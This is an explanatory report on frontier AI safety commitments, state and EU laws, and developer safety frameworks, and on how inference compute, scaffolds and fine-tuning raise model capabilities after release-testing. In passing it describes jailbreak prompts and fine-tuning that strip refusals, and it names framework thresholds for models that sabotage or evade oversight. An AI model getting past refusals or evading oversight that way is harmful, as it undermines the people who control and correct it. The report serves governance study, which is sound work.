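# Frontier AI safety commitments and model-level rules: can they cover capabilities gained after release?

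## What do safety commitments and rules for AI models cover?

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and, if they find any, to add safeguards or hold the model back. Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have put related duties into law. Most of these promises and laws apply to individual models. A duty begins when a company trains a model above a certain size or finds a certain ability in it, and falls mainly on that company. People can make a model more capable after its release by giving it more computing time, better software, further training or special data, and tests done before release may miss the abilities it gains.

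### Where a model's abilities come from

A developer might train a model to write computer code, and a software firm might then build it into an agent, a program that finds and repairs faults in customers' systems with little human help.

The developer trains the model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text and code. The training software improves these predictions by repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, work through hard problems step by step and refuse dangerous requests. The base model is the product of both stages, before anyone adds tools or software to it.

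Developers and legislators measure the size of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The laws set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The developer now sells access through an API, which the software firm's agent uses to send requests to the model and receive answers. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so it can watch for misuse, tighten its filters or cut off a customer. If it released the model with open weights instead, anyone could download and run it, and the developer could not recall the copies or see what people did with them.

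Once the firm has access, it can improve the agent's performance without waiting for a new model. It can use more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. The agent might then reason for an hour instead of a minute, or write fifty repairs and keep the one that passes the customer's tests. The firm can also improve the scaffold, the software that lets the model open files, run programs, keep notes and pass parts of a job to other copies of itself. And it can fine-tune the model by training it further on, say, a few thousand past repairs, usually for a small fraction of what the original training cost. The firm can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own machines, but through an API it depends on what the developer offers.

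*Position*, a paper on the limits of current AI governance (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), calls such improvements "non-model gains" because they come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. The term also covers gains from restricted assets, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. According to the paper, some products built on frontier models push the limits of what AI can do, though most do not. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

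All this makes testing harder. Before release, the developer wants to know whether its coding model could not only repair a bank's network but also break into one. Just asking the model a list of questions would understate the danger, so the testers build their own scaffold, allow generous inference compute and perhaps fine-tune the model. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. A test result therefore depends on both the model and the testers' effort, and it will be too low if the software firm later builds a better scaffold than theirs.

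### Why the rules attach to the model

Goemans and colleagues define model-level governance as governance measures "informed by an AI model's capability profile", meaning what the model can do. This includes tests for dangerous capabilities, controls on access to the weights, and training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but not export controls on chips or legal protection for whistleblowers. Laws with a training-compute threshold fit the definition less directly because they use the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability.

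The approach assumes, in the paper's words, that capability is "primarily a function of the compute and data used during training". Scaling laws provided good evidence for this. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error follows a power law in training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the error by a roughly constant proportion. If training determines most of what a model can do, one thorough examination at the end of training covers most of the capabilities of anything later built on the model.

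The paper argues that this premise is weakening, since pre-training now accounts for less of the overall progress than it did before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. But it does not discard the premise. It accepts that many of the best-known agent systems, including Big Sleep, ran on frontier or near-frontier models, and it calls for other forms of governance to complement rules for models, not replace them. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which is subject to model-level rules, and this is relevant to the paper's proposal that other companies share the work.

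Regulators had practical reasons for choosing the model and its developer. Frontier training costs so much that only a handful of companies attempt it, few enough for a regulator to deal with. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and developers including OpenAI, made an early case for concentrating on these companies. It gave three grounds: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a company cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. Each is a reason to act before release, while one company holds the weights and makes a single decision, because afterwards the software firm and thousands of other customers make their own.

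Anderljung and colleagues suggested identifying the models that deserved attention by starting with those trained on a very large amount of computation. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text of SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The law requires state officials who review its definitions to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold has these virtues, and a capability test lacks them. A company has to plan and pay for the compute for a training run in advance, whereas nobody can establish a model's capabilities before the model exists.

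Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use. They said it should eventually depend on more than compute, since better data and algorithms also produce leading models. They also wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when new enhancement techniques appeared after release. SB 53 accounts for such enhancements to a small extent, because its compute total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning, but its definition does not mention inference compute or scaffolds.

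### The instruments, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of promises to the Biden administration. The fact sheet, preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes a commitment to internal and external security testing before release. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Those promises did not cover models already on sale that month, regardless of what anyone later built around them. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

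Two months later, developers began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, which evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of these frameworks, describes their history in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

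Governments then explicitly asked for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

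The European Union adopted its AI Act in the same year. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places heavier requirements on such models (DLA Piper, 2025). California followed with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and its most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

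New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Legislators then amended it to bring it closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as described in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The state opened registration for large developers in November 2026. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists as starting in 2027.

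### What "voluntary" and "binding" mean in practice

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may damage its reputation, but the commitment itself carries no penalty. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted that the promises of July 2023 were not enforceable and created no new regulation. The Seoul text also sets no penalty for signatories that fail to meet their commitments. Ten months after the French summit of February 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, only ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

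Legislators built on the frameworks that did appear. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so it made the practice compulsory. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek, according to the section reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, contains the same duty, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced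 a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

In these two states, the law lists the subjects a framework must address, but the company decides most of what the framework binds it to do. If the developer of the coding model has written in its framework that it will retest the model whenever a customer's scaffold markedly improves its hacking ability, California can fine the developer for failing to do so. If the framework doesn't include that commitment, the Attorney General has little to enforce on that point.

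One argument for this arrangement is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. But the arrangement also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since the state can penalise it for breaking any specific commitment it makes. The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the framework duty applies to a developer.

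### How model-level governance can fail

Such rules work only as well as developers can find and contain dangerous capabilities before release. Goemans and colleagues identify three ways this can fail.

The paper calls the first problem "elicitation failure", meaning that developers find it harder to bring out in testing what their models will do once other people use them. For example, testers might conclude that the coding model cannot penetrate a well-defended network, but six months later someone might link several copies of it to better tools and succeed. The paper concentrates on this problem and argues that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient". Building a good scaffold takes skill and some inference compute but costs far less than pre-training, so far more people can attempt it than any developer could employ as testers. Once one of them finds a method that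 works, others can copy it freely. Better base models also allow more elaborate combinations, so testers would have more to try. The paper supports its argument with individual cases and calls for better measurement. It makes a good case that developers can miss capabilities but doesn't establish how often they do.

A "mitigation failure" occurs when testing finds a dangerous capability but the safeguards fail to block it. For example, a developer learns that its model can write working attack code and trains it to refuse. A user then finds a prompt that gets past the refusal (a jailbreak) or, if the weights are open, removes the refusal by fine-tuning. More thorough testing would not have helped, because the developer already knew of the danger but had no reliable way to prevent it.

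The remaining problem, "overhang cost", is a rise in the harm expected from each capability that testers miss. Missing a model's ability to find unknown flaws in banking software, for example, could do far more damage than missing its ability to write slightly more convincing phishing emails. The risk from an incomplete test is roughly the chance of a miss multiplied by the harm that follows. A developer whose tests keep missing one dangerous capability in twenty therefore faces a growing risk if those capabilities become more dangerous, even though its testing has not got worse.

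## How much can a model gain after it has been trained?

The danger of an incomplete test depends on how much a model can improve after testing ends. Goemans and colleagues sort these improvements by source. "Inference gain" comes from spending more computation on each task. "Systems gain" comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. "Asset gain" comes from something the developer does not have, such as classified data. They think other sources may matter later, such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning during use. Real systems often combine several sources. For example, an agent that hunts for software flaws needs tools to inspect the code and enough computation to try many attacks.

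### More computation per task

Models read and write tokens, so researchers usually measure inference compute in tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) estimates that each token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, or weights, plus an extra amount that grows with the length of the text. A model with 100 billion parameters that processes 100 million tokens on one task therefore performs about 2 × 10^19 operations. The European threshold for training is 10^25 operations, about 500,000 times as many.

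A user can put the tokens into one long attempt, in which the model plans, checks its work and corrects mistakes, or divide them among many parallel attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a task 5% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts. The user still has to recognise the right answer. Running a program shows whether it works, and a hacker knows when a break-in has succeeded. Where no such check exists, the user can take the most common answer, a method called majority voting.

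A model can also combine its own attempts. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models this way, and Goemans and colleagues cite the result as one of their cases. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) had the model write sixteen solutions to each problem. They drew sixteen random groups of four from this pool, showed the model each group and asked it for an improved solution. The sixteen new solutions formed the next pool. After ten rounds and 160 responses per problem, they picked one solution at random. The model's score rose from 43.9% to 73.2% on AIME-25, a set of thirty competition math problems, and from 49.6% to 56.7% on a coding benchmark.

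These results put the small model level with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on some tests, but the larger models were tested without the same help. Majority voting over the same number of responses raised the AIME-25 score to 68.3%, so most of the gain on that test came from generating more responses rather than from the new method. On a second set of competition problems, voting reached only 35.0%, while aggregation reached 47.6%.

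Goemans and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, beat Google's Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The scores in DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), only partly support this. The standard model scored below Gemini 3 Pro on all eight reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek separately trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone and with a weaker penalty for long answers. This variant beat Gemini on four of the eight benchmarks, all in mathematics, by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it used more than twice as many tokens as Gemini but scored 30.6% to Gemini's 37.7%.

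DeepSeek produced the longer reasoning through training, so this case doesn't show what a user could add to a finished model, but another experiment in the same report does. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the standard model often ran out of room for its working notes. Clearing out old tool results whenever the space filled up let it continue, and its score rose from 51.4% to 67.6% with no further training.

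Adding computation takes money but little skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that a tenfold increase in tokens improved results on simulated cyber-attacks while "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". Whether the developer notices the extra computation depends on where the model runs. Venkatraman and colleagues also applied their method to Gemini 3 Flash, through Google's public API, and raised its score on a set of abstract puzzles from 37.8% to 59.3%. That was better than Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost. Google could count those requests and could have capped them, but Alibaba can't see how much computation people use when they run its open-weight model, Qwen, on their own hardware.

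### Scaffolds and tools

One of the simplest scaffolds, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and takes another. Other scaffolds divide the work. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe, in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions and further copies rate them. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

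Some parts of a scaffold help more than others. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, describes an experiment in which software automatically revised a scaffold that began with little more than a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, long-term memory accounted for 5.6 percentage points of improvement and tools for 3.3, while the revised instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3 points on their own. The finished scaffold also worked with models from four families, so a good design can be reused with models other than the one it was built for.

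METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two models, according to Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). Some of this work is now automated. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Every scaffold improved its results, and the best sometimes helped more than switching to the full GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. A scaffold's quality depended mostly on which model wrote it. A scaffold designed by people still did better than the model-written ones.

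A developer that serves the model through an API sees the text the scaffold sends and the model's answers, but not the scaffold's code. It may see only part of the work if the scaffold also calls other companies' models. If the model's weights are open, the developer sees none of this.

Big Sleep, Google DeepMind's agent for finding software flaws, is the best-known example of a systems gain that Goemans and colleagues cite. They give no result for the same model without its code browser and debugger, so the case doesn't measure how much the tools added. Goemans and colleagues also list several systems from outside groups that automate parts of the same work.

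### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects remain whatever software surrounds the model. The trainer can show the model examples of good work or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts succeed. In distillation, a stronger model writes the examples and a weaker one learns from them. DeepSeek used a version of this with its own models. It trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained its final model on their output, which brought that model almost to the specialists' level.

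*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. It cites an estimate of $50 million for the computation behind GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. The most ambitious post-training costs far more. DeepSeek spent over 10% as much on post-training as on pre-training.

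Fine-tuning does not always add to the gains from other methods. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the small Qwen model ordinary reinforcement learning and then applied their aggregation method. It did worse on four of five tests than the original model did with the same method. When they trained it specifically to combine solutions, it did better than the original on most of those four.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer can inspect the training data and refuse the job. Distillation is harder to monitor, because the developer of the stronger model sees only requests for worked answers. The weaker model trained on those answers may belong to someone else, and no tests will show its new abilities unless its owner runs them.

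### Restricted assets and continual learning

Besides its list of undisclosed software flaws, a government might hold unpublished data on pathogens, or a private network on which to rehearse attacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a model with access to such things could gain dangerous abilities that its developer could not have found in testing. Few organisations hold these assets, and the main difficulty is getting hold of one. A model can use a classified document by reading it, without any further training. If the work happens on a government's own secure computers, the developer may see none of it. For the same reason, nobody outside can measure the gain, and Goemans and colleagues say its size is very hard to estimate.

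Continual learning would create a similar difficulty in ordinary use. Today's models mostly keep the same weights after release, partly because training on new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones (catastrophic forgetting). If researchers overcome this problem, two copies of one model could become different depending on what each had experienced, and a test of the original would not accurately describe either copy. Anyone with a long-running agent could then increase its capabilities unintentionally. The cost would depend on how often the weights changed, and the developer's ability to observe the changes would depend on whether it hosted the updates. A scaffold with long-term memory already provides some of the benefit of continual learning, since the model can reread its notes from earlier tasks.

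### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to put such improvements on one scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, compares an enhancement with the alternative of training a bigger model:

1. Take a model trained efficiently with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance without the enhancement.
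2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that an unenhanced model would need to perform as well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and then outperformed GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Most of the estimates are lower bounds like this one, because the researchers took scores from other people's papers and ran no experiments of their own.

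| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on facts and mathematics | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Agent that divides up tasks and learns from mistakes | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 |
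| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1 |

*A selection of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues.*

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The survey warns that an enhancement that matches five times the training compute on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall. More training tends to improve a model across the board, while a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* later tried to build forecasts on these numbers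 but found the data insufficient. It was unclear how well different enhancements combine, and the paper called for direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of an ill-defined "average task".

The survey also supports the idea of asset gain less than Goemans and colleagues suggest. They cite it as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. Fine-tuning on the cleaned scientific text was worth a more than 67-fold increase in mathematics. The figure rose above 2,000 only when the model also took a majority vote, which used more than 64 times the usual compute per question, so the higher figure combines gains from data and inference. The one other estimate above 1,000 concerns training a model to follow instructions, which every major developer now does before release, and none of the data behind either estimate was secret.

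Developers have built other enhancements into models, as they did with instruction-following. In 2023, step-by-step reasoning was a prompting technique. Developers have since trained models to do it unprompted, so the base model now includes that gain. Multiplying a 2026 model's training compute by the factors in the table would therefore count some of the same improvements twice.

### The same model with more tokens or another scaffold

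Later researchers have run the experiments that Davidson and colleagues lacked. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They allowed far more tokens than evaluators usually do and let the models submit up to 999 answers. They also used AISI's results from two sets of hacking tasks.

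AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the hacking results as a time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

| Study | Test and change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues | Expert-level mathematics, from 1 million to 10 million tokens | +11.7 percentage points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, from 64,000 to 5 million tokens | +11.9 points |
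| McFadyen and colleagues | Command-line tasks, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens | +1.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Software engineering, from 16 million to 30 million tokens | +0.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Medical conversations, from 16,000 to 10 million tokens | +0.3 points |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 80% time horizon of the best models rises from about 2 to 14 hours |
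| AISI | Simulated attacks on whole networks, from 10 million to 100 million tokens | up to 59% better |
| Starace | Everyday assistant tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in three scaffolds | 14 to 28 points between best and worst |
| METR | Long software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code or ReAct | no significant difference |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for such work. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase in the budget raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. In medicine, every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

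Some of the larger gains deserve less weight. In half of the runs by McFadyen and colleagues, the software told the model whether each answer was right, which few users could do. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The mathematics result rests on only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models. This concern applies less to hacking, because a real attacker also finds out at once whether an attack has worked. The 14-hour horizon may even be too low, since all ten models in that part of the study were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

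A tight token limit affects results most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to billions for a week's. One of its simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about twenty hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stops at 2.5 million will record a failure even if the model could finish the attack with more.

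But each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's cyber tests, every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds three points, gaining fifteen points requires 32 times the tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same pattern from a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a partly random search through skills the AI has already learned.

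The measured effects of scaffolds vary more. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 14 points in the full data, and by 28 points after he removed runs spoiled by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. The simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

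In METR's tests, Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in plain ReAct, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in Triframe. METR too had reason to expect a large effect, because Anthropic and OpenAI optimised these commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, whereas METR's scaffolds are general-purpose. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. METR's explanation is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, and its tests ran without anyone watching.

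A result from the research group Epoch AI falls between these extremes. The Decoder reports that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent in Epoch's analysis. Scores also improved significantly when Epoch upgraded its own test of that benchmark in February 2026, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so the scaffold's share of the improvement is unknown.

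### Does the base model still set the limit?

Critics of the case for wider governance can accept all these numbers and still argue that the model is the right thing to regulate. They say extra computation and clever software can only draw on abilities the model acquired in training. If so, the most dangerous systems will be controlled by whoever controls the best models.

There is good evidence that the underlying model limits how much can be gained after training. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same budget. Eighteen months of model development therefore raised the result nearly sixfold, while using ten times the tokens raised it by at most 59%. The oldest of the five models tested stopped making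 progress well before it ran out of tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues found a similar limit when they combined sixteen attempts at a problem over several rounds. Each round brought the average solution closer to the best in the pool, but if none of the attempts had found the right answer, combining them seldom produced it.

Goemans and colleagues reply that the number of people who can do something dangerous may grow even if the most that anyone can do stays the same. This could happen under the pattern AISI found. Suppose a model's success rate is a + b × log10(tokens), where a depends on the model and b is the gain from using ten times as many tokens. Reaching a success rate S then takes 10^((S − a)/b) tokens, so a new model whose a is higher by b needs a tenth as many. If the new model has open weights, many more people can afford an ability that only a well-funded group could afford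 before.

How fast this happens depends on how closely cheap models follow the best ones. Three MIT researchers argue that returns to training compute will shrink and that models built on modest budgets will approach the leaders, according to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026). But to DeepSeek's researchers, who build open-weight models, the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening in late 2025.

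The reply is plausible, but its evidence is indirect. The small Qwen model caught up with larger ones in competition mathematics and coding, not in designing weapons or breaking into networks, and no study has counted how many people can reach a given level of danger. The objection is also incomplete. It shows that the model limits what a system can do, but a developer still has to find that limit. AISI's estimate for a frontier model rose from 2 hours to 14 with no change to the model.

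The two positions would converge if later gains shrank as models improved, but the evidence suggests that gains from inference compute are growing. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, and that the time horizons of frontier models grew about 60% faster when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A developer that keeps the same test budget would therefore miss more of what each new model can do. The trend is an average, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks.

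How much a scaffold adds to a trained model depends on the task. Goemans and colleagues expect simple aids to matter less as models improve and complex systems to matter more. Coding results fit the first half of that prediction. Starace cites a study in which better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%. *Harness Engineering* reports that more recent models reach about 74% with a deliberately minimal scaffold, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% in every setup its developer tried. On GAIA, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions.

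It is also unclear how often a scaffold can lift a weaker model above a stronger one. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of frontier models reversed from one scaffold to another, while Starace cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which the ranking stayed stable. The shrinking gains in coding are also inconclusive, because when a model already solves three-quarters of a benchmark, a better scaffold has little room to raise the score.

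## How do developers' own safety frameworks work, and when do they require new tests?

If better tools can raise a model's score long after release, a test result can go out of date even though the model hasn't changed. Whether the developer has promised to test again depends on its safety framework. The three most important frameworks, because of the models they cover, are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). They work in much the same way before a release but differ more in what they require afterwards.

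### From a threat to a decision

A framework starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause a catastrophe with an AI model and how. For example, a person with basic training in biology might use a model to produce a known pathogen. OpenAI tracks a danger like this only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not have been able to cause it already with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must either take effect at once or be impossible to remedy.

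OpenAI uses these criteria to decide what to test. In 2025 it concluded that persuasion did not meet them and moved it out of its framework. Google, by contrast, has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

The company then describes the ability that would make it possible to carry out the threat. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets its threshold at the minimum set of capabilities needed for one of them. In the pathogen example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021.

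A threshold like this is described in words, so testers need measurable stand-ins for it. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. It can follow these with a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of the model. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the real one, to warn it that a model might cross the real threshold before the next round of tests.

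A model that reaches a threshold needs two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the weights from theft. Deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and checks on users' identities, limit what people can do with the model through the company's products. Deployment measures depend on security measures because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

The developer then decides whether to go ahead, and ordinarily nobody outside the company has a vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function".

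### The three frameworks in 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. The first two cover AI systems that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical and biological weapons, and systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. There is no threshold for hacking, which the May 2025 version listed as a capability to investigate.

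For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. It no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its competitors do not. It also no longer specifies in advance which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes Risk Reports, in which it presents its evidence, estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify that risk.

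Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on 17 April 2026, centres on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The April version added two lower Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to identify risks of "significant" but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

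Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. At Critical, OpenAI also promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

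OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is due for replacement. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, after a security incident and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds, and on 28 September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for training practices as unfinished. No new version of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December. The changes announced in August concern sealed-off research environments, monitoring and alignment during training and internal use. A rewrite limited to those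 subjects would not cover what OpenAI should do when outsiders improve a model it has already released.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. Its rules on new assessments are more specific than those in the Preparedness Framework, as the case at the end of this section illustrates.

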